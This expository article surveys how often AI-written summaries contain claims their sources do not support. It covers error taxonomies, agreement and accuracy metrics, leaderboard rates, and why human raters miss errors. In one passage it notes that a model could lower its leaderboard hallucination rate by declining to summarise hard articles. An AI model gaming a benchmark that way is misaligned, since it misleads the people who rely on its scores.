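# Unsupported claims in AI-written summaries: why human raters miss them and how well automatic checks find them

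## What it means for a summary to be unfaithful

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to shorten a document, called the source, while keeping its main content. An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summariser writes new ones. Large language models write abstractive summaries when asked to sum up a report or a meeting.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) sorts summary sentences by how much they copy from the source. Some repeat a source sentence whole, some take a stretch of one, some delete words from one, and some join pieces of several. Others paraphrase freely, using phrases that occur nowhere in the source. A sentence copied whole can hardly assert something the source does not, though it may mislead out of context, but a sentence that joins pieces easily can. In one of the paper's examples, the source reported that the world's oldest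 person had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday, and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898. The summariser combined pieces of the source into a new claim, that she "has died on March 5, 1898".

Durmus and her co-authors also had crowd workers (raters hired through an online platform) judge the output of several programs. When one of these, BERTSUM, was trained on CNN and Daily Mail highlights, which stay close to the wording of the article, 95% of the judgements on its sentences were "faithful". This fell to 61% when it was trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence introductions in fresh words. The collections differ in more than wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but the lower figure for XSum is what one would expect. A program can therefore improve its score just by copying more, which Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in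 *Faithful or Extractive?*, call a naive way to gain faithfulness.

### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source states or implies every claim in it. A claim that the source neither states nor implies is unsupported, and much of the literature calls it a hallucination. A claim is factual if it is true, whatever the source says.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries with expert labels, gives an example of how faithfulness differs from factual accuracy. If a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that says "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful. A summary that repeats the passage's claim would be faithful but false.

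Research on news summaries mostly leaves out claims that are faithful to the source but false. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) assume that the source articles are correct, so a faithful summary cannot be false. That assumption seems harmless enough for BBC articles, but it would not be for a witness statement or a random web page.

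### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

A summariser can go wrong by misusing material that the source contains, which is an intrinsic error, or by adding material that it does not contain, which is an extrinsic error. The terms as used here come from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, who illustrate them with a BBC article on the choice of Zac Goldsmith as Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. Five programs summarised it in one sentence each:

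- One wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article, so it is an extrinsic error (presumably a trace of Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time).
- Another had "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" chosen as a candidate. Khan is in the article and so is the office of mayor, but nothing there says that he had held it. This is an intrinsic error.
- A third called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", again intrinsic. The article does not deny this. It simply never says that he had stood before.
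- A fourth described the bid of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 election. No such MP existed. The year is also missing from the article, but it is right, and the BBC journalist's own summary included it.
- The last wrote "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which the article supports.

Intrinsic errors can also be true. If an article mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of President of the United States, a summary containing the phrase "President Obama" adds a connection that isn't in the article.

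Other researchers define the two types differently. Bao and colleagues call an error intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is both unsupported and untrue. Under those definitions, Goldsmith's earlier candidacy changes from an intrinsic error to an extrinsic one, and "2016" no longer counts as an extrinsic error. Anyone comparing counts by type across studies therefore needs to check the definitions first.

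### Whether true additions are errors

Researchers disagree about claims like that "2016". Maynez and colleagues accept an addition if it is true and makes the summary better, because people also draw on what they already know when they summarise. A good sports report, for example, shows an understanding of the game. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an article that mentioned only "Mr Juncker". The summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which helps readers who have never heard of him. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that true additions could lead to better summaries.

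How much of the information a summary adds is true depends on the summariser. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic errors, where a summary adds information that isn't in the source, were false. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in summaries by BART, a stronger model, and found 441 additions that were true and 421 that were false or that they could not verify.

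*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic checks across eleven datasets, takes the strict position and judges a text by its source alone. Its reason is that the truth of a statement about the world depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever judges it, while support in a given text is a better-defined question. Judging truth can also require knowledge from outside the source. Qi and colleagues built pairs of summaries from an article that mentioned an incident in Belfast, adding "a city of the United Kingdom" to one and "a city in America" to the other. Neither detail is in the article, so a rater who wants to pass the true addition and fail the false one has to know or look up where Belfast is. That is easy for Belfast, but the right answer for a company's chief executive may depend on the month. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024)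 accordingly has a separate category for additions that were once accurate and are now outdated.

Much of the disagreement arises because readers use summaries for different purposes. Juncker's title helps someone who wants to understand the news. But someone who reads a summary in place of a patient's notes will assume that every line comes from those notes. If the summary adds the usual drug for a diagnosis, the addition is dangerous because it is plausible. The annotation prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for clinical summaries, rules out any use of clinical knowledge or plausible inference.

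Even the strict rule needs a boundary, though, because understanding any text takes some knowledge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss a source which says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. A summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament. To a golf fan this is a paraphrase, and to anyone else it is an addition. They put the distinction in logical notation. Write *D* for the source, *E* for knowledge of the world and *s* for the summary sentence, and let ⊨ mean "logically implies":

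- The source supports the sentence if *D* ⊨ *s*.
- It contradicts the sentence if *D* ⊨ ¬*s*.
- The sentence is "Out-Dependent" if *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do.
- The sentence is fabricated if the source does not contradict it and even *D* and *E* together do not imply it.

Annotators who labeled a sentence "Out-Dependent" had to cite a web page that settled the matter. They gave about 9% of sentences this label, compared with about 15% that were contradicting or fabricated. So when instructions don't mention outside knowledge, many judgments depend on each rater's own standard.

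The choice also changes how models rank. Bao and colleagues label additions "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome them, and "questionable" if the case is disputed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clearly unwanted claims in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. Counting questionable claims too raised the figure to 62%, and counting benign ones as well raised it to 84%, which put the model joint seventh. These percentages do not carry over to ordinary use, because the study kept mostly summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed. Giving true additions their own label, as both groups did, seems clearly the best practice, since readers can then decide whether to count them for their purpose.

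### The unit of judgement

A rater can judge a whole summary, a sentence, a single claim within a sentence, or a span of words. Under the usual rule for combining these judgments, a summary is faithful only if every part is. If a summary has three sentences, two faithful (scored 1) and one unfaithful (scored 0), this rule takes the minimum, 0, and the summary fails. An average would give 0.67. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that when people give one verdict on a whole summary, their verdicts often behave more like the average, so a summary they label faithful may still contain unfaithful parts.

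Under the strict rule, the same output yields very different rates depending on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted. In *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), linguists judged summaries of dialogues sentence by sentence. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, summarised the main topics of broadcast interviews, 8.8% of its sentences and 22.2% of its summaries were unfaithful. If each sentence is unfaithful independently with probability *p*, a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one unfaithful sentence with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summaries in the collection average about 2.7 sentences, which gives 22%. At eight sentences, about half the summaries would be unfaithful with the same error rate per sentence. Ding and colleagues' figure of about 6% for GPT-5 is a share of sentences, so the share of summaries with an error must be higher unless the errors are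 concentrated in a few summaries.

A yes/no verdict on a summary also doesn't show how many errors it contains. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, a 2025 dataset paper, records 2,131 errors in 1,405 summaries, and roughly 45% of the summaries had more than one. Judging smaller units keeps that information but can miss some kinds of error. Cao and colleagues counted only names, places, dates and numbers, so their count would miss a wrong verb, such as "elected" where the article says "selected as candidate".

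When several raters judge the same text, the rule for combining their verdicts matters as much as the unit they judge. Maynez and colleagues had three raters mark spans, and counted a word as an error only if all three had marked it. By that rule, about 23% of the 2,500 summaries were faithful. *TRUE* used the same annotations but counted a summary as unfaithful if most of its raters had marked any error, which reduced the faithful share to 10.2%. The annotations are still used in yes/no form. *Thomson* (2026), on continual learning for frontier models, lists 1,250 items from them as a test.

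### Measuring raters and checkers

To score a rater, or a checker (a program that does the same job), a study compares the verdicts with reference labels, the judgements that the study treats as correct. Suppose that 10 of 100 summaries are unfaithful. Rater A approves all 100. Rater B flags 12 and is right about 6 of them.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries flagged (of 10) | 0 | 6 |
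| Faithful summaries flagged (of 90) | 0 | 6 |
| Plain accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 76.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.49 |

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it is the same for both raters. Recall is the share of real errors that the rater finds. Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, so it is undefined for Rater A, who raises no flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries judged correctly and the share of faithful ones judged correctly. Rater A averages 0% and 100% for a score of 50%, the same as expected from a coin toss, while Rater B averages 60% and 93.3% for a score of about 77%.

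Precision depends on how common errors are. If 50 of the 100 summaries were unfaithful and Rater B's recall and balanced accuracy stayed the same, precision would rise from 50% to 90%. A checker can also have high precision and low recall. When Ding and colleagues prompted the language model DeepSeek-V3 to act as a checker, it had a precision of 90.1% and a recall of 21.3%, so about nine in ten of its flags were correct, but it missed almost four in five errors. Its balanced accuracy was 60.4%.

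Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if both parties assigned labels at random, each at their usual rate. Rater B flags 12% of summaries and the reference labels flag 10%, so by chance they would agree on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 80.4%. They agree on 90%, which gives a kappa of 0.096 / 0.196 = 0.49. For Rater A, the expected chance agreement is 90% and kappa is 0. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It estimates chance from all raters' pooled labels and can handle missing judgements and graded labels.

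Studies mostly use these agreement figures to compare raters with one another when no reference labels exist yet. In that case, the figures are not evidence of accuracy, because two raters who overlook the same errors can agree perfectly. Maynez and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 for marking individual words. Bao and colleagues report an alpha of 0.75 on clear cases and 0.58 with questionable cases included, both measured after their annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, alpha was as low as 0 in places.

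## How often summaries contain unsupported claims

### The human count of 2020

Maynez and colleagues made one of the first large human counts of unsupported claims. They drew 500 BBC articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four by programs and one by the BBC's own journalists. Three raters, all fluent in English and trained in two pilot rounds, read each of the 2,500 summaries with its article. They were told to mark the words that the article did not support and to ignore how well the summary read. The programs are long obsolete, so the count does not describe current ones, but it shows where unsupported claims come from. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one error of each type.

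| Author of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN, a recurrent network that can copy words from the source | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BERTS2S, a Transformer that starts from the pretrained model BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

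These figures are conservative because a word counted only if all three raters marked it. In a second round, raters checked whether the summaries with marked words were true even though they were unfaithful. That round included 1,869 of the 2,000 program-written summaries (93%). Only about 1,531 (77%) had words that all three raters marked, so the larger number presumably includes summaries that a single rater marked.

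Professional journalists did no better than the programs, but their "summaries" are the opening sentences of their own articles, which they never meant readers to check against the remaining text alone. Almost all their unsupported claims were additions, which Maynez and colleagues presumed true and did not check. The programs made additions about as often, but theirs were mostly false. The programs also misrepresented what the article did contain at more than twice the journalists' rate.

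The share of unfaithful summaries also does not measure how much of each summary is wrong. PTGEN and BERTS2S had extrinsic errors in nearly the same share of summaries, but the raters marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in PTGEN's output and 9,302 in BERTS2S's.

### Where unsupported claims come from

One cause of unsupported claims is the training data. XSum uses each news article's introductory sentence as its summary, and that sentence may contain a first name or a year that appears nowhere else in the article. A program trained on the collection's 204,045 examples learns to include details that the article lacks. It can't find those details in a new article, so it fills in likely ones.

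Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, ran an experiment that supports this explanation. They trained two copies of the same model, BART, on Multi-News, a collection in which professional editors summarise clusters of news articles. One copy received at most 800 words of each cluster and the other at most 500. Both were trained on the same editors' summaries, so the 500-word copy was trained on more summaries whose support was in the missing text. Crowd workers then judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries per copy, and rated 73.5% of the 800-word copy's sentences faithful, compared with 66.5% of the 500-word copy's. The 500-word copy also used more new wording, which itself leads to errors. When Dreyer and colleagues estimated both rates at an equal amount of new wording, the gap shrank from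 7 points to 4.5.

The training objective rewards this kind of guessing. During training, the program reads the source *D* and predicts the reference summary one word at a time. Training lowers the loss

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *D*),

where *y*ₜ is word number *t* of the reference summary. The loss depends only on the probability of that word, whether or not *D* supports it. Take the year 2016 in the Goldsmith example, which the journalist wrote but the article lacks. If a program gives "2016" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it gives only 0.01, because nothing in the article points to that year, the loss is 4.6. Over many articles, training therefore favours the program that guesses.

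The problem continues when the program writes a summary, because it searches for a sequence of words with high probability, and a first name that often follows "UKIP leader" can score higher than anything in the article. Maynez and colleagues expect this most from programs that make poor use of the source, since these work much like an ordinary language model, which continues a text with whatever usually comes next.

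Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general text, gives the model background knowledge to guess from. TranS2S and BERTS2S have the same architecture and differ mainly in that BERTS2S starts from a pretrained model. BERTS2S produced fewer unfaithful summaries, and about 10% of its summaries with extrinsic errors were true, compared with about 5% for TranS2S. So pretraining seems to have helped the model stay closer to the source and guess better when it didn't.

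Current language models write summaries on instruction rather than simply imitating one collection, so the quirks of XSum presumably affect their summaries less. Background knowledge presumably has more effect, because these models have much more of it.

### Kinds of error

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, use finer categories of error than intrinsic and extrinsic. Their examples all refer to one short passage, which reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To develop it, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines, and then show successful trials. The passage adds that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

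| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They" expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year, after a sentence that mentions no people. |
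| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects statements | Scientists must show successful trials and then sequence the DNA. |
| Out of article | Information that the source lacks | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | The sentence has no clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Out-of-article errors are the same as extrinsic errors, and the five types above them in the table are mostly intrinsic. Grammatical errors are neither, but Pagnoni and colleagues include them because nobody can check a sentence against its source when the sentence has no clear meaning.

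Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test applied this scheme to 2,250 summaries, with three workers on each sentence. A sentence counted as wrong if most of them found an error, and a summary if any of its sentences did. By that count, 43% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles contained an error, and so did 92% of the XSum summaries. The mix differed too. Out-of-article and entity errors were the most common in XSum, whereas entity and coreference errors led in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which have about three sentences each. (A one-sentence summary has no room for errors between sentences.)

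Pretrained models made errors in far fewer summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. BERTSUM and BART made errors in 23% and 27% of their summaries, compared with 62% for an older program called Bottom-Up. Most of the improvement came from fewer errors within single statements. Wrong pronouns and wrong links between sentences persisted and made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The XSum summaries came from the same four kinds of program that Maynez and colleagues had studied, yet the rates are higher. The rate for BERTS2S rose from 73.1% to 83%, and the rate for PTGEN from 75.3% to over 96%. Part of the increase must come from requiring only a majority of raters to agree, instead of all three. Counting bad grammar probably also contributed, and would explain why PTGEN's rate rose the most. In a separate check by Maynez and colleagues, 20.3% of PTGEN's summaries contained incoherent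 wording, compared with 9.5% for BERTS2S.

### New wording and error

To isolate the effect of new wording, which a comparison between collections cannot do, Dreyer and colleagues changed how much a trained program copies without training it again. While the program writes, their method multiplies the probability of any stretch of *f* copied words by

2^(−*f*²/*h*²),

where *h* sets the strength of the penalty. With *h* = 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability. With *h* = 2, it divides the probability by 16. The inverse of the formula rewards copying.

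They measured new wording as 100% minus the summary's overlap with the source. The overlap is the harmonic mean of five shares. Four are the shares of the summary's single words and two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that occur in the source. The fifth is the share of the summary's words that appear in the source in the same order, with gaps allowed. Crowd workers judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. All figures are percentages.

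| Setting | CNN/Daily Mail: new wording | CNN/Daily Mail: faithful | XSum: new wording | XSum: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying (*h* = 2) | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| No change | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| Mild penalty (*h* = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Strong penalty (*h* = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

So new wording introduces errors even when the model and the articles stay the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because a penalty on copying forces the model away from the words it would otherwise choose, which may cause errors that paraphrasing without the penalty would not.

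Differences in wording also leave much of the gap in faithfulness unexplained. At 50% new wording, the trend lines put the CNN and Daily Mail model at 84.4% faithful and the XSum model at 56.7%. The true gap may be wider, because the crowd workers who judged XSum summaries saw the articles with the introductory sentence put back, and that sentence supported some additions that Maynez and colleagues would have counted as errors.

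### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Vectara, a company that sells a checker called HHEM, ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims. In late 2025 it launched a second version of this leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, on subjects from sport to law and medicine. They range from easy news stories to technical manuals, and the longest have about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Vectara prompts each model to use only the article, infer nothing, and keep the summary within 20% of the article's length. HHEM scores each summary as a whole from 0 to 1, without human review, and any score under 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

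At launch, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones. They were also much higher than on the first version of the leaderboard, which used 1,000 articles, because the new material is harder.

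The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing the hard ones, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised. The rate also depends on how accurate HHEM is. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives the limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for building another leaderboard, based on an LLM judge.

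Google's FACTS Grounding covers more than summaries. The model receives a document and a request, which may or may not be for a summary, and has to write a long answer that the document supports. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version in December 2025. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the examples private. Here too, language models are the judges, and they judge each answer as a whole. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro comes first overall and has a grounding accuracy of 69.0% (±2.1 points), so about 31% of its answers failed.

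LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published scores, lists an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 87.8% on the original version of the test. Google changed both the examples and the judges between versions, so the drop from 87.8% to 69.0% is not evidence that its models became less faithful.

The lowest figure comes from a 2025 study of medical summaries by Asgari and colleagues, cited in *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026). Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, or about 190. They classed 44% of these as major, meaning that the error could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so roughly one in 155 of all the sentences had a major hallucination.

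Williams's own study produced very different results. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised the public registry records of 200 clinical trials for three audiences (doctors, patients and insurers), producing 1,800 summaries in total. A small entailment model then estimated the probability that the trial's record implies each summary sentence. The mean probability was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini.

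The mean probability sets a minimum for the share of unsupported sentences, though it doesn't give the exact share. The study counts a sentence as supported if its probability is above 0.5. GPT-4o's mean is 0.160, so at most 32% of its sentences can be above 0.5, because a larger share would raise the mean above 0.160 even if every other sentence scored zero. By this checker's standard, at least 68% of GPT-4o's sentences therefore lacked support, as did about half or more of Gemini's.

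These rates are not reliable estimates of the models' real error rates, because a different checker could have produced a very different rate from the same 1,800 summaries. Williams also had one person score 51 of the summaries for unsupported claims, on a scale where 1 is a clear violation and 3 is fully faithful. The average was 1.55, the lowest of the six qualities scored, although the prompts had forbidden information from outside the record. So the human reader also found many unsupported claims, but generally not in the summaries that the checker scored low. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.06. With only 51 summaries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22, but even 0.22 would be weak.

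### From sentences to summaries

Even a small error rate per sentence, such as 1.47%, matters because people who rely on a summary usually read all of it. If errors are independent, a rate of 2% per sentence means that about 18% of ten-sentence summaries contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183). The table applies the same calculation to other rates and lengths, including the clinicians' 1.47% and the 6% per sentence that Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5.

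| Error rate per sentence | 3 sentences | 10 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1.47% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 25.6% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 6% | 16.9% | 46.1% | 71.0% |

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a difficult source can cause several in one summary. If 2% of sentences contain an error and each summary has ten sentences, the share of summaries with an error can range from 2% (every bad summary is wrong in all ten sentences) to 20% (no summary has more than one error). Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of this range.

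Mild clustering of errors has little effect on the share of summaries that contain one. If half the summaries have a sentence rate of 0.5% and the other half 3.5%, the average is still 2%, and 17.4% of summaries contain an error. With stronger clustering, where nine tenths of the summaries have no errors and the rest have a sentence rate of 20%, the average is again 2%, but only 8.9% of summaries contain an error. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a study reports only the sentence rate.

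The same arithmetic affects rankings. Suppose two models both make errors in 1% of their sentences, but one writes four sentences per summary and the other ten. On a leaderboard that counts whole summaries, the first would have an error rate of 3.9% and the second 9.6%. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which readers can check before concluding that one model is more careful than another. Length may also explain part of Vectara's finding that longer articles lead to more unfaithful summaries. The prompt allows a summary up to 20% of the article's length, so summaries of longer articles can have more sentences, each of which could contain an error.

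### Why the rates do not form one series

Arithmetic can roughly convert these studies' rates to the same unit, but it can't remove the other differences that keep them from being comparable. The clinicians' rate of 1.47% per sentence becomes 13.8% for a ten-sentence summary. That almost exactly matches Gemini 3 Pro's rate on Vectara's leaderboard, but only by coincidence. The clinicians judged medical summaries, while Vectara used a program to judge summaries on topics as varied as panic attacks and circuit board pins.

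The choice of source texts can change a rate just as much. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) wanted difficult texts for testing checkers. They had nine models summarise 200 texts from each of nine collections, and an LLM judge looked for errors in the summaries. They then kept 25 texts from each collection, choosing only texts on which at least one model had failed.

Such a filter can raise low error rates proportionally more than high ones. If each of the nine models errs independently on 2% of texts and the judge is perfect, 16.6% of texts pass the filter, and each model's error rate on those texts is 0.02 / 0.166 = 12%. If each model instead errs on 10% of texts, five times as many, its rate on the filtered texts is about 16%, which is only about a third higher.

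The 73% to 79% from 2020 and Vectara's 3.3% come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. The 2020 programs learned to imitate introductory sentences that usually contained something the article did not, while Vectara's prompt forbids such additions. A modern model that wrote introductions in the BBC's style, adding details such as full names and years, would fail many of the checks that Maynez and colleagues applied, even if every word were true. Summarisers have very probably become more faithful since 2020, but measuring by how much would require giving old and new models the same articles and instructions and having the same raters judge the results.

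## How many unsupported claims human raters miss

To judge a claim in a summary, a rater has to read the source, remember the claim while looking for the passage behind it, compare the two, and decide whether any difference matters. The rater can miss an error at any of these steps. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story in which a woman called Margot gathers up some AirTags (small tracking devices) and the narrator, Jane, throws them out of the window. In the summary, Jane forces Margot to throw them.

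A rater who reads the story quickly may remember only that two women got rid of some trackers, which fits the summary. A more careful rater may check that the trackers went out of the window but not who threw them. A rater who searches the story for support may stop at the line where Margot gathers the trackers, because it has the right name and objects. The rater also has to infer that "I" in the story is "Jane" in the summary. A rater who notices the difference may still think it too small to count.

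Raters make mistakes even when the source is a single sentence. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) collected 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence about the same content. One source sentence reported that a home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary sentence said that the home "was built for inspection". Crowd workers ranked the incorrect sentence above the correct one in 16.1% of the pairs. Some of these may be labeling errors, since the labels also came from crowd workers.

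### Ninety-six summaries of short stories

Subbiah and her co-authors wanted texts that anyone could read in a few minutes, so they took 32 stories, averaging about 770 words, from two Reddit forums for amateur writers. Three language models each wrote a one-paragraph summary of every story. Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2 wrote 33 of the 96 summaries, and the newer GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 wrote the rest. All of these models are now out of date, so the study is more useful for what it shows about raters than for its error rates.

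The first test compared raters hired through two sites. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, and four from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, judged whether each summary was faithful. A summary passed if at least three of the four workers from a site called it faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers passed 64%. The authors did the same task and passed 45%.

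The last two figures match those the paper reports for the older models' 33 summaries, so this test probably covered only those. Over all 96 summaries, the authors passed 55%. If the test did cover only the 33, a 97% pass rate means raters flagged just one as unfaithful, while the final labels count 25 as unfaithful. Subbiah and her co-authors stopped using Mechanical Turk and warn others against using it to judge faithfulness.

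For the main experiment, three Upwork raters judged all 96 summaries sentence by sentence and gave a reason for every sentence they rejected. All three had passed a short test, which included spotting an invented promotion in a summary. A summary failed if at least two raters rejected the same sentence. The raters agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, and 63.5% of the summaries passed. Most studies would have treated these judgments as the correct labels.

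Subbiah and colleagues instead collected two more sets of labels. For the first, three of the authors labelled every summary independently, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed, which took about ten hours in all. For the second, which they call the hybrid protocol, three new Upwork raters judged the summaries with a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4. When the three sets were merged, the share of summaries labelled faithful fell from 63.5% to 37.5%.

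| | Upwork raters, by sentence | Authors | Upwork raters with GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa between raters | 0.85 | 0.27 (before discussion) | 0.23 |
| Unfaithful summaries flagged (of 60) | 35 | 43 | 50 |
| "Easy" ones flagged (of 20) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Hard" ones flagged (of 40) | 15 | 23 | 30 |
| Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.2% | 85.8% | 70.8% |

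Three attentive raters, checking short texts one sentence at a time, missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. A summary counts as "easy" if all three protocols flagged it, so the perfect scores in the easy row are true by definition. The sentence-by-sentence raters caught 15 of the other 40 (37.5%). The easy errors tended to concern a story's main events, while the hard ones tended to involve smaller details or distortions of meaning.

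The two zeros in the table are also true by definition. When merging the labels, the authors accepted every error that they or the sentence-by-sentence raters had found, and reviewed only the hybrid protocol's flags for mistakes. The first two groups therefore have a precision of 100% whatever they flagged. A stricter reviewer might have rejected some flags. In one story, a stray terrier believes its name is Tomorrow because a girl once told it "I'll see you tomorrow" with such feeling. The labels count "a small terrier named Tomorrow" as an error, on the grounds that the reader can tell this isn't its real name. That seems debatable, since the story is told from the dog's point of view.

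The true number of unfaithful summaries is probably higher than 60. The sentence-by-sentence raters flagged 24 of the 43 that the authors flagged, or 56%. If the two groups' misses were independent, 56% would also be the raters' recall over all unfaithful summaries, and since they flagged 35, the total would be about 63. But errors that are obvious to one group tend to be obvious to the other, which increases the overlap and makes 63 too low. A summary also counts as caught if the raters found any error in it, so recall for individual errors may be lower than 58%.

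### Why close agreement did not mean high recall

In one story, the narrator dreams of a woman on Valentine's Day and repeats that "her heart was mine". When she arrives for dinner, he kills her and eats her heart. A summary said he "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day", and raters who checked it sentence by sentence missed the error, although it is obvious once someone points it out. When all three raters share a misreading, it counts as agreement and raises their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose 60 sentences are unfaithful, 30 obviously and 30 subtly. If all three raters flag exactly the 30 obvious ones, they agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) but find only half of the unfaithful sentences (a recall of 50%).

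The authors initially agreed with each other much less than the Upwork raters did. All three gave the same label to only 46% of the summaries, yet after their discussion they had found more errors than the Upwork raters. Low agreement can mean that each person noticed something the others missed, which they can then share in a discussion. The kappas are not strictly comparable, because the authors labelled whole summaries, where one overlooked detail can reverse the verdict, while the Upwork raters labelled sentences.

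Discussion raises agreement whether or not it makes the verdicts more accurate. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, had two linguistics students rate the quality of 50 summaries of posts from a customer-service forum. Their agreement (kappa) on overall quality was 0.23 when they worked alone and 0.64 after they discussed their ratings. Raters can't settle how good a summary is by checking a text, so the two may have persuaded each other without becoming more accurate. Faithfulness is a better subject for discussion, because one rater can point to the relevant source passage and the others can read it.

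### Giving raters a list of possible errors

The hybrid protocol found more unfaithful summaries than either of the others, including six that both had missed. In one of these, a woman "is turned down by a gay man who calls her a Karen". In the story, the man turns her down, but his husband calls her a Karen. The two events are close together, so a reader can easily merge them unless prompted to check who spoke.

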